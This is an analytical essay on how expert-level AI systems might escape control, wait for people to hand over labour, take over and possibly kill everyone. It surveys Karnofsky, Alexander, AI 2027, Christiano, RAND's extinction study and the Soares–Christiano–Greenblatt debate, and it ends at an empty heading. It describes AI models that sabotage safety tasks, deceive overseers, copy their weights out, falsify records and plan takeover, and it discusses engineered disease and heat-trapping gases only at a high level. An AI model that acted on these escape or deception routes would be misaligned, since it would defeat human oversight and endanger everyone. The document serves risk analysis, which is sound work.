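Karnofsky thinks that running very few human-level AIs as a precaution could in some ways be even more dangerous than running many. He describes the computing power that people aren't using for such AI with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that got free could copy itself onto other machines, find a few human helpers, earn money and rent more machines, with few other AIs competing for them. To outsiders it might look like a group of people running a trading firm.

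Suppose governments had limited human-level AI to 1% of the chips running at the end of 2025. Those chips would support about 2 million digital workers. The other 99% could support more than 200 million if an escaped AI took control of them.

But growing from one copy to millions would take many rounds of earning money and renting chips, and each round would leave evidence such as contracts, bills and higher electricity use. With so few AIs to watch, people could also check each one more thoroughly. Karnofsky's second case is most convincing if a government restricts the AIs but leaves the chips unregulated, because the restrictions would then do little to hold back an escaped AI. The case doesn't describe late 2026, when developers run about as many instances as they can afford.

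### Dependence on human labour

AIs that humans could no longer switch off would still need electricity. Scott Alexander raises this problem in his Astral Codex Ten post comparing AI to the CIA. If AIs killed everyone with no further plan, the power stations would stop, the data centres would shut down, and the AIs would "die" too, which only an AI with very strange goals would accept.

Data centres also need repairs, because cooling systems leak and chips fail. Replacement chips come from factories that depend on a long chain of human suppliers. The AIs wouldn't have to run the whole human economy, since much of it produces things software doesn't need, such as food and housing. They could also keep running for years on parts salvaged from abandoned machines. But they would need enough robots to maintain power plants, move parts and build new robots before the old ones wore out.

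Nobody knows how many robots that would take. A million, roughly the workforce of a large city, might be barely enough. If the AIs needed one robot for every 100 of the world's five billion working-age people, they would need 50 million. Either way, the robots would have to be about as good with their hands as people.

To last, AIs would have to either build a robot workforce first or keep people working for them. Those workers would have bargaining power. In 1974, for example, a miners' strike helped bring down the British government. But a strike against AIs could succeed only if the workers knew they were working for AIs and could act together.

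Dependence gives no protection against an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, or that wrongly believes it can manage alone. It also wouldn't stop a person who wanted everyone dead, including themselves.

### Waiting for people to hand over the work

Alexander's answer to the dependence problem is that AIs could wait. In his story, a hostile AI behaves like today's models. Some researchers report worrying signs from their experimental tools. The developer spends six extra weeks on safety and then releases the model, because nobody wants to lose to China. AI takes most jobs and does most of the real work in the rest. Armies replace soldiers with drones, factories replace workers with robots, and the robots build more robots.

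By sometime in the 2030s, or much later if the sceptics are right, robots outnumber people, and machines run the whole supply chain from mines to data centres. If the AIs turned on people then, they would have plenty of robots to act through and would not need human labour.

On this route, people would build and pay for everything the AIs needed, so the AIs wouldn't have to break in anywhere or set up a secret base. That makes it the most plausible way for expert-level instances to take control, since doing a job well and keeping quiet takes less skill than defeating an army.

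Waiting is also risky for the AIs. Developers replace their models often, so a hostile model that waited ten years would be obsolete for most of that time. Its plan would survive only if later models shared its aims, by chance or because it had helped to train them. If people also had a 20% chance each year of exposing the plot or training it away by accident, the plot would last ten years only about 11% of the time. If 50 million digital workers each revealed something about the plot once in a million working days, there would be 50 slips a day.

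Alexander makes the opposite point about the defenders. Their controls have to work every time, for as long as humanity lasts, because the AIs have to win only once. Controls with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a century. Which side benefits from more time depends mainly on whether people use it to learn how to detect and remove hostile aims.

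Alexander also admits that his story raises questions. If there were many different AIs, people might bargain with some of them against the others. People could also refuse to automate their armies, or threaten to destroy the data centres if the AIs attacked. They could fit robots with self-destruct switches, but he thinks a superintelligence might break the cryptography that protects the switches. Expert-level instances couldn't count on doing that, although Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme shows that such protections can fail unexpectedly.

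### *AI 2027* and Christiano's version

The most detailed scenario in which an AI waits before taking control is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-4 does most of the research on its own successor. In the autumn of 2027, monitoring by a weaker model shows that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when random noise is added to its internal workings, as if it had been sabotaging those tasks. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, but a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

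Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. By December Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it gains officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. In 2028 the United States and China, each urged on by its own AI, set up special economic zones where AI does the planning and few rules apply. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries' AIs negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves the AIs. The AIs kill nearly everyone in mid-2030, when people are in the way of new factories and the robot economy can run without them.

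Agent-5 is superintelligent, so it is not one of the expert-level instances Karnofsky had in mind. But *AI 2027* notes that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The industrial part is harder to imagine without superintelligence, because the robot economy's rapid growth depends on superintelligent designers and managers.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and found that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario had expected China to merge its AI projects by the middle of the year, which apparently had not happened. The group's largest error was overestimating how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, since the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. These grades cover the early part of the scenario,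 which is mostly about software and computing power. The takeover depends on the robots and politics of 2028 to 2030, which nobody can grade yet.

In Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), companies and governments use AI to improve whatever they can measure, and the measures gradually stop matching what people want, though nobody plans this. A police force, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them. People get richer for a while, so experts can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Any country that slows down falls behind.

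In Christiano's scenario, some AI systems come to seek influence because systems that do so perform well in training. They behave usefully as long as people could recover from their misbehaviour. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack makes some automated systems fail. These failures cause others, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect.

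The takeover in *AI 2027* requires a conspiracy that survives the change from one model to the next. In Christiano's version, many systems only have to find, at about the same time, that good behaviour no longer benefits them. Catching one of them would not expose the others. His version fits a population of expert-level instances with thousands of different owners better than a central plan does. But systems that seize influence separately may fight one another as well as people, and nobody might end up in charge. Humans could then lose control permanently without any AIs having taken over.

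### Friction

Toby Walsh thinks that stories like these confuse intelligence with power. In his September 2026 CNA commentary, *How would AI kill all humans?*, he calls data centres a real-life version of the paperclip factories he imagines, and notes that people are increasingly pushing back against them. Politics also supports his view, since the cleverest people in a country rarely run it, and others can ignore even a million brilliant advisers who have no authority. Those who do govern depend on thousands of people to carry out their orders.

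The physical economy also changes slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* mentions regulation and the time needed to build factories as reasons sceptics expect AI to change the economy gradually. Such delays would give people more time to notice a problem and react.

But data centres also show the limits of friction. OpenAI leased its 10-gigawatt site despite the protests and delays. Opposition can slow such projects or move them elsewhere, but it has not outweighed the money behind them. AIs that were waiting to take control would have the same money behind them, because they would be doing what companies and governments wanted. In *AI 2027*, governments cut the red tape because each fears the other. Friction is good protection against AIs that openly work against people, but it helps much less against AIs that people want to use.

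### Warning signs

Hostile AIs might not try something small and fail before they try something big, so people might not get the time to respond that many expect. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. Christiano adds that if people succeed in stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one before the failure they can't recover from.

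The intrusions of summer 2026 were clearly a warning sign. The companies disclosed them, outsiders investigated, and Anthropic's newer models did better in repeat tests. The companies also kept releasing more capable models. The response was far from negligent, but much milder than it would have been if people had believed a takeover was close.

Future responses could be worse. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) warns that humanity may react with extreme incompetence. It cites a training run at OpenAI in which a programming error reversed the reward, pushing the model to write the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. In *AI 2027*, a fictional committee has plenty of warning, but the evidence is ambiguous and stopping would give a rival the lead. Real companies and governments could easily face the same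 situation.

The 2026 incidents also count against the waiting route, because a model biding its time would have had good reason to avoid attacks that brought in investigators. If a future hostile model were as careless as the models in those incidents, people would probably catch it while they could still switch it off. But, as with cheating, penalties might teach later models to hide their misbehaviour better.

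### Defenders with AI

Defenders would have AI too, and at first more of it, because developers and governments own most of the chips. They can use it to find and fix security holes in their own software before an attacker finds them. The work on HAWK was an example of this.

A company has to protect every system it runs, because an attacker needs only one way in. AI can help both sides search for security flaws, but the company also has to install the fixes, often on machines that other people need to keep running.

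The security of the companies that build the models does not seem to be safely ahead of attackers. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents. A year earlier, Kokotajlo had said that security staff at such companies assumed Chinese spies had probably already got in. Together with the attack on Hugging Face, this makes it plausible that a model could copy its weights to computers its developer cannot shut down.

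Escaping would still be much easier than holding on to a large amount of hardware. Defenders could cut the power to a captured data centre even after losing every contest between programs. Karnofsky answers that AIs might greatly outnumber human security workers and coordinate with the AIs that were supposed to be helping those workers. OpenBrain makes this danger worse by putting Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. Real defenders can avoid that mistake by using several different models and keeping switches that only a person can operate. Both precautions cost money and slow work down, so companies in a close race may be tempted to drop them.

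### Robots, energy and institutions in late 2026

AIs could do without people only if robots could do most of the manual work in an industrial economy, including building more robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025. About 2 million are in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). But most industrial robots repeat a narrow set of movements, and people have to set them up and repair them.

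Humanoid robots can move around in places built for people, so they are closer to what AIs would need, but there are far fewer of them. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that many of those sold in 2025 went to research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI, and did no productive work. Carmakers were testing single- or double-digit numbers of them.

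Humanoid robot shipments rose from 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to 19,100 in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), which also gives a forecast of 60,000 for the whole year. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that Tesla has stopped making two of its car models and turned their assembly areas into lines for its Optimus robot. This is a small version of Kokotajlo's idea that a company with superintelligent AI would convert car factories to make robots. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, but he warned investors that growth would be slow and that reliability was still a central obstacle. Tesla will keep all the robots it makes this year for testing and data collection.

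| Robots | Number per month |
|---|---|
| Humanoids, forecast for 2026 (TechNode) | 5,000 |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 (IFR) | 50,000 |
| Tesla's target for Optimus at the end of 2027 | 87,000 |
| Humanoids, Bank of America forecast for 2030 | 100,000 |
| Robots of all kinds in *AI 2027*, end of 2028 | 1,000,000 |

TechNode also gives a forecast of 500,000 humanoids for 2030, while Bank of America expects 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow steadily between those years, the two forecasts imply a total of 1.1 to 2.4 million humanoids by the end of 2030. If AIs needed only a million robots, there might be enough by then, provided the robots were capable enough. If they needed 50 million, shipping that many would take about 40 years at the rate Bank of America expects for 2030.

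The build-up could be much faster if robots built the factories that make robots. *AI 2027* notes that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and imagines a robot economy that doubles in about the same time. Kokotajlo adds that grass doubles every few weeks, so physics allows even faster growth, but grass is a poor guide to what factories could do in 2030.

AIs would also need power stations, grids and chip factories that could run without human staff, and no country has these. Solar panels and batteries need less attention than a coal plant, so a small base might run on them for some years with little maintenance. But a base of a million digital workers, drawing 80 megawatts continuously, would need about 8 square kilometres of panels. An array that size would be hard to overlook, and the base's chips would eventually wear out.

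Institutions could change faster than robots or power stations could be built, because handing authority to AI requires no construction. For the waiting route to work, people would have to give AIs control over money, infrastructure and weapons, and then lose the ability or the will to take it back. Delegation has gone furthest in AI research, where Anthropic says Claude leads more than a quarter of the company's work. This matters more than it would in most industries, because AIs that do the research could influence the aims of their successors. In most other places, people still sign the contracts, set the budgets and command the soldiers, even when they ask an AI for advice.

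A company can hand its purchasing or research over to AIs within weeks, but building a new factory takes years. People may therefore give AIs a lot of authority well before AIs could manage without people. If AIs took control during those years, they could keep it only as long as people kept working for them.

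## Judging whether any means could kill everyone

Many people doubt that anything could kill everyone because they think humans are too numerous, scattered and adaptable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that someone who predicts extinction has to show more than how a global disaster would start and spread. They also have to show why nobody could stop it, why no group anywhere would live through it, and why any survivors could not adapt. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

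Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND tried to build such an argument, although they doubted that they could. They published the result in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

### The hypothesis RAND tried to refute

Vermeer, a physical scientist, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his article in Scientific American, describes how they tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use each of three dangers that people already regard as threats to the species (nuclear war, disease and climate change).

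One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not have proved it, because an AI might use a means other than the three the team examined.

### Nuclear war

RAND's team concluded that nuclear weapons probably could not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. People live too far apart for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The CNN story on Scripps News, by contrast, describes these weapons as "generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life".

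The last comparison is reassuring only if people could have survived that meteor. Scholars disagree about this, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's peer-reviewed survey of the research, *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Researchers have estimated the toll of nuclear war more directly. Most deaths would come from famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. One group of climate modellers estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. Another group expects less smoke and milder effects. Toby Walsh, in CNA, puts the possible toll at perhaps half of humanity. Even if 5 billion people died, more than 3 billion would be left.

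An AI would also have to get the weapons launched. RAND's team considered three ways this might happen: a government could give AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make them, or it could gain control without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times, the team judged that strict safeguards rule out an AI-caused launch "at present", but that this could change if governments gave AI a part in the decisions or an AI gained control without permission. Heidy Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. That isolation was an obstacle for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, but it didn't keep the worm out, because someone brought it in on a USB drive.

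Whether a nuclear war could cause extinction depends less on the safeguards against it than on how many people would survive. If every safeguard failed, the war would be one of the worst events in history but would probably leave billions of people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh reaches much the same conclusion, and adds that a nuclear war would severely weaken humanity's ability to cope with anything else.

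### Disease and the arithmetic of survival

The RAND team did consider pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Natural diseases have never come close to killing everyone. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, though the diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the people already living there. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. The RAND team was worried about engineered diseases, which it thought could probably be made almost 100% lethal.

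"Almost" matters a great deal here. Vermeer notes that if a disease killed 99.99% of people, more than 800,000 would survive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. With a world population of 8.3 billion, the numbers are:

| Share of people killed | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.999% | 83,000 | 100 |
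| 99.9999% | 8,300 | 10 |
| 99.99999% | 830 | 1 |

To leave fewer than about 4,000 people, a disease would have to kill more than 99.99995% of humanity.

The last column shows a weakness in judging by the world total alone. If deaths were spread evenly, 8,300 survivors would be scattered in tiny groups across the planet. Many would never meet, and some would be too old to have children. If 99.99% of people died, about 19 in 20 villages of 500 people would have no survivors, although a large city would have enough to form a community. The species might therefore die out even if more than a few thousand people initially survived. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the loss of the ability to reproduce from extinction itself, which would come later, when the last person died.

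But deaths would not be spread evenly, because a disease can only kill people it reaches. If *r* is the share of people who catch it and *d* is the share of those who die, then:

survivors = 8.3 billion × (1 − *r* × *d*)

Suppose a disease infects 99% of people and kills 99.99% of those infected. About 84 million people survive, nearly all of them because they never caught it. Raising the death rate among the infected to 100% would barely change the total, leaving 83 million survivors.

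The survivors in this case would also be better placed to recover, since whole communities would escape together, with their families, tools and food. RAND's team saw these communities as the main obstacle to extinction. They would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them some other way. The team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

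Walsh adds that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, because victims who die quickly have less time to infect others. This is a tendency among natural diseases, with exceptions, although Walsh calls it a rule of biology. It gives some reason to expect that someone designing a virus would struggle to make it both highly contagious and highly deadly, but it does not show that doing so is impossible.

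### From a design to a working pathogen

Eric Xing objects to an earlier step, doubting that an AI could easily turn a design for a deadly virus into a real one. He compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions, where the order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings must all be right and one misplaced piece makes everything collapse. He argues that designing drugs would be easy if biology were as predictable as the stories assume.

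This is a good reply to anyone who treats a design as a weapon. It is weaker as an argument that the task is impossible, because companies do develop drugs, after many failures. Some AI designs also work. Walsh mentions that Stanford researchers used an AI model to make 16 new viruses for at most a couple of hundred thousand dollars. But making a working virus is a much smaller achievement than making a disease that would kill nearly everyone.

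Many instances could propose designs quickly, but they could not speed up the laboratory tests. No laboratory test could show that a disease would reach almost everyone on Earth, which matters most for extinction. A failed attempt would also alert the whole world.

Xing's second point is that chemical weapons are rare, even though blueprints for them are on the internet, because laws and police control the supply chains for materials. That is probably part of the explanation, but another part may be that very few people want to use such weapons. The lack of attacks does not show how well the controls would work against many capable attackers. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence might avoid some of the controls by tricking a researcher who already has a laboratory. Expert-level instances could try to deceive people too, but the specialists would know about as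 much as they do.

Published estimates of the danger differ widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites researchers who consider the chance of an extinction caused mainly by an engineered disease "extremely low" but do not rule it out. Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century, though his figure is for existential catastrophe, which also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. None of these researchers had data on a comparable event, so their estimates are mostly judgement.

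### Heating the planet

RAND's team did not think ordinary climate change could kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people would move to places that were still habitable, including the poles if necessary. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill also consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, while other researchers complain that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases.

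But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the full report, in which the team calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team described neither of the other two dangers so strongly. The heat would also kill scattered communities whose isolation might protect them from a plague.

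The team also wrote that it was unclear how AI would help cause this. A few hundred million tonnes is an enormous amount, though less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year. Spread over ten years, it would mean making tens of millions of tonnes annually, with all the factories, raw materials and electricity that requires. The AI would have to hide the purpose of this industry, and its effects on the air, from every government and climate scientist, which would be extremely hard. AIs that already controlled the world's industry and governments would not need to hide it, so this danger looks much more serious after a takeover than before one.

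### Several means at once

RAND's team acknowledges that a capable attacker who wanted to kill everyone might combine several methods. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise suggests that if disease ever contributes to human extinction, it may well do so together with other causes.

Each method can be less deadly if several are combined. If three disasters each killed 99% of the people still alive, only about 8,300 of the original 8.3 billion would remain. But this assumes that people who survive one disaster are no more likely to survive the next, which is probably wrong. A self-sufficient community on a remote island might escape both war and disease because it is isolated. If the same 1% of people escaped all three disasters, 83 million would survive.

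Survivors could also die out later. The RAND team warns that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, even if it was large enough to recover. Some evidence suggests that small populations can last. One study cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh uses the long survival of humans and their close relatives to estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending the species in any given year. For most of that history, there were few people and no farms. But most people today don't know how to live without farms, as early humans did. A hostile AI, unlike a natural disaster, could also search for survivors.

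### What RAND says an AI would need

From the three cases, the team drew up four things that an AI would need in order to kill everyone:

1. It would need the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover its plan in time.
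4. It would need to keep working without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The fourth requirement is related to the AIs' need for human labour, but it applies even to an AI indifferent to its own survival, because the AI would still have to kill everyone. Society would collapse long before the last isolated communities died, and the data centres would probably stop with it, leaving nothing to pursue the survivors. Of all the requirements, this is the one the machines of late 2026 are furthest from meeting. It applies less to heat-trapping gases, which would remain in the air whether or not the AI was still running.

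Expert-level instances come closest to meeting the third requirement. Many people already act on advice from AI, and the instances in the OpenAI incident tried to falsify their records. But deceiving a few people for a week is much easier than hiding a worldwide project for years, and those instances did not stay hidden.

The first requirement is the most open to dispute. A human could supply the objective instead of the AI, and extinction might not require such an objective. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible disasters by who intends to kill: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI, or nobody. In its story about a disaster nobody intends, robots take over most work during the 2030s and gain legal rights and political power in many countries. Companies increasingly sell to machines instead of people. Covering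 farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution that is harmless to machines builds up. People protest but don't have enough money or votes to change anything, and most of them starve.

Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, and that seems right for secret projects. Nobody makes and conceals hundreds of millions of tonnes of an unusual gas without a purpose. Critch and Tsimerman's story doesn't need secrecy, because machines already run the economy and people can no longer stop them. Human activity has unintentionally destroyed many species in a similar way. The story therefore shows that RAND's first requirement doesn't always apply, but only by assuming that humans have already lost control.

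It also stops short of extinction. Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and in several of their stories "most" or "almost all" people die. By RAND's arithmetic, killing almost all humans could still leave millions alive. A machine economy might eventually cover or poison the whole planet, but small groups could live for a long time on land the machines had no use for.

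RAND concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, and Vermeer writes that the idea is "not absurd". He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is uncertain. He instead favors cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases, all of which would help even if AI never turned hostile.

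Later accounts have made the finding sound firmer than it was. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says the researchers accepted that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be. The report calls one of its three scenarios a true extinction threat, which is hard to reconcile with that account. The column also quotes Vermeer as saying more recently that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", since each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. This is a fair criticism of precise percentages, and it also applies to confident denials, because nobody can test the assumption that some people would always survive.

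### Dangers that nobody has listed

RAND examined only three familiar dangers, which limits its conclusion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that chimpanzees probably couldn't list all the ways humans could wipe them out. He thinks people are in the same position with a superintelligence, which might, for example, remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

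This is a strong objection to using the report as proof that a superintelligence could not kill everyone. The objection is weaker when the report is applied to expert-level instances, but even they could do a great deal of research. A physicist in 1900 could not have predicted nuclear weapons, yet people built them 45 years later without superhuman intelligence. RAND's list is therefore most useful for the first few years after expert-level AI arrives, and becomes less reliable as the instances make new discoveries.

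### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on such dangers, replied to RAND the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that the RAND team analysed the wrong kind of attack, because those who seize power by force seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They kill or disable enough people to show that resistance is hopeless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million, and after which the Netherlands surrendered. The same share of today's world population would be roughly a million people. A conqueror might need to kill only that share to take control, far less than the 99.99% killed by RAND's hypothetical disease, which still fails to cause extinction.

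The Observatory says that once AIs are in control, they can bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". They could use methods that would be too slow or too conspicuous in an attack. If the world's population shrank by 10% a year, it would fall below 3,000 in about 140 years. At 1% a year, it would take about 1,500 years. The AIs could search for isolated communities one at a time, and nobody would have the power to stop them.

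This answers much of RAND's case. Survivors of a sudden attack are safe only if the attack ends, and an established AI government would have no need to end it. It would also have no need for secrecy, so the greenhouse gases become a more realistic danger. One reader objected that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study methods of killing everyone, not methods of gaining power. RAND did choose that scope, but if the easiest way to extinction starts with a takeover, a study that leaves takeovers out will make extinction look harder than it is.

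The Dutch example is weaker than the general argument. German troops had already invaded the Netherlands and could occupy it once the fighting stopped. AIs would need soldiers or robots to do the same. The Dutch also surrendered because they expected most of their people to live. People who believed that surrender meant death would have much less reason to give up, so AIs planning extermination would have to conceal their plan until resistance was impossible. The last difference supports the Observatory's argument, because the occupation ended after five years with help from foreign armies, and a world ruled by AIs would have none.

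The Observatory's reply also does not remove the earlier obstacles. The AIs would first have to win control of the world and then hold it, for centuries if they used the slower methods, and they would have to spare the workers they still depended on. Once they no longer needed those workers, the number and distribution of humans would offer little protection, and whether anyone survived would depend mainly on the AIs' goals.

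## Judging whether AIs in control would let people live

AIs that ran the world could kill everyone without wanting anyone dead. Nate Soares explains how in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which considers an AI indifferent to people. More energy and materials would help with almost any goal, so the AI would keep taking them. It would have no reason to spare the land people live on or the plants and sunlight they depend on, because it could build on the land, burn the plants and collect the sunlight.

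### Death as a by-product

Heat alone might be enough to cause human extinction. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun. If a robot economy started at humanity's current rate and doubled its energy use every year, roughly the pace in *AI 2027*, it would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs within 13 years. If that energy came from fusion or from solar panels in space, the Earth would then have to give off twice as much heat as it does now, and its average temperature would rise by more than 50°C. Most places would become too hot for people to live outdoors well before that.

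Soares answers the usual objections by saying that an AI could mine both asteroids and the Earth, and that the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. People haven't wiped out cows, but that is partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's raw materials into something more useful. Horses are a less reassuring precedent because their numbers fell sharply once cars replaced them, and those that remain are alive because some people enjoy having them around. Soares thinks humans would likewise survive only if the AI cared about them.

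His argument is convincing for an AI that has no concern at all for people and can rebuild the planet. Most of the dispute is about how likely an AI is to have no such concern.

### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, in a comment under Soares's post, complained that it contained no numbers. He guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to build its industry in a way that kept the Earth habitable. Christiano thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. An AI that starts later reaches fewer galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries distant ones out of reach. But that loss is spread over billions of years, and a month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years.

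A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on many causes, including helping aliens and treating fictional characters well. If AIs were at all similar, very slight concern for humans could be enough to save humanity.

Letting people live is this small a sacrifice only if the AI expects to reach other stars. On Earth alone, it would be a large one, since farming takes up about a third of the land. A population of expert-level instances would start out confined to Earth, and would have to care about the very distant future to consider a month's delay a small sacrifice.

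An AI that cared slightly about people might also be unwilling to give up even a billionth of its resources for them. A billionth of the galaxies it could reach might be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, and an AI that valued another galaxy more than human survival would take the galaxy. Slight concern helps only if the AI sets aside a small share of its resources for people regardless of what else it could do with that share, as some donors do for charity. This is natural for humans, but nobody knows whether AIs would do the same.

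Christiano thinks that minds form their preferences messily, so an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it. He could see putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not 10%. Soares answers that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as fully aligning it. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something similar to humans, but he expects it to replace humans with a version it liked better. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

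The little evidence available slightly favours Christiano. Richard Qi and colleagues' cheating version of Claude still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless it knew it was being graded, so flawed training doesn't necessarily remove all concern for people. But nobody has been able to observe how an AI behaves when people have no power over it.

### Greenblatt's three causes of death

Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on this disagreement in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and asks how many people die. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He counts someone as dead if the AIs rewire their brain against their will and make them a very different person, but he doesn't count someone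 who agrees to live on as software.

People might die because AIs' industry makes the Earth uninhabitable, as in Soares's argument. They might also die during the takeover, if killing them helps the AIs to win or to stay in power. Finally, the AIs might want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. Greenblatt thinks this last case is unlikely but possible, because humans feature so heavily in AIs' training that AIs could end up with strange preferences about them.

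An AI's slight concern for people would mainly protect them from its industrial expansion, where sparing them would take so little of its resources. An AI that needed to kill people to win a war would have to care about them a great deal to hold back. Slight concern might also keep people alive without preserving the world they live in. Greenblatt notes that an AI could boil the oceans and keep humans alive in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software using perhaps a trillionth of its resources.

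Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs in power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care about people or because someone else would reward them for it. He includes rewards from aliens whom the AIs might eventually meet. He also includes "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do the other a favour because they predict that the other will do the same. Soares regards much of this as too exotic to matter to someone who wants to know whether they will die.

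### Why slight concern might not be enough

Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motive would fail at about 20%. One possible reason is that the AI is impatient. Suppose it values getting something next year 10% less than getting it this year. It would then lose almost 1% of what it wants by waiting a month, which is millions of times more than a billionth. But an impatient AI would have less reason to take over, especially if the takeover was slow, and would be more willing to accept a deal with people.

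Rivalry between AIs is a more serious problem. If two AIs each have an industry that doubles every year, and one starts a month late, its industry will always be about 6% smaller. If the industries double every month, it will always be half the size. Each AI might therefore keep growing at full speed to avoid falling behind, even if both would prefer to slow down for people's sake. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. Christiano's assumption that there would be several powerful AIs seems more realistic for a population of expert-level instances with many different owners.

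An AI might also fail to spare people because doing so is too small a priority to get its attention. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, a billionth is $100, which is too little for managers to spend time on. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. He thinks AIs in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better, so he finds this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

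### How the estimates add up

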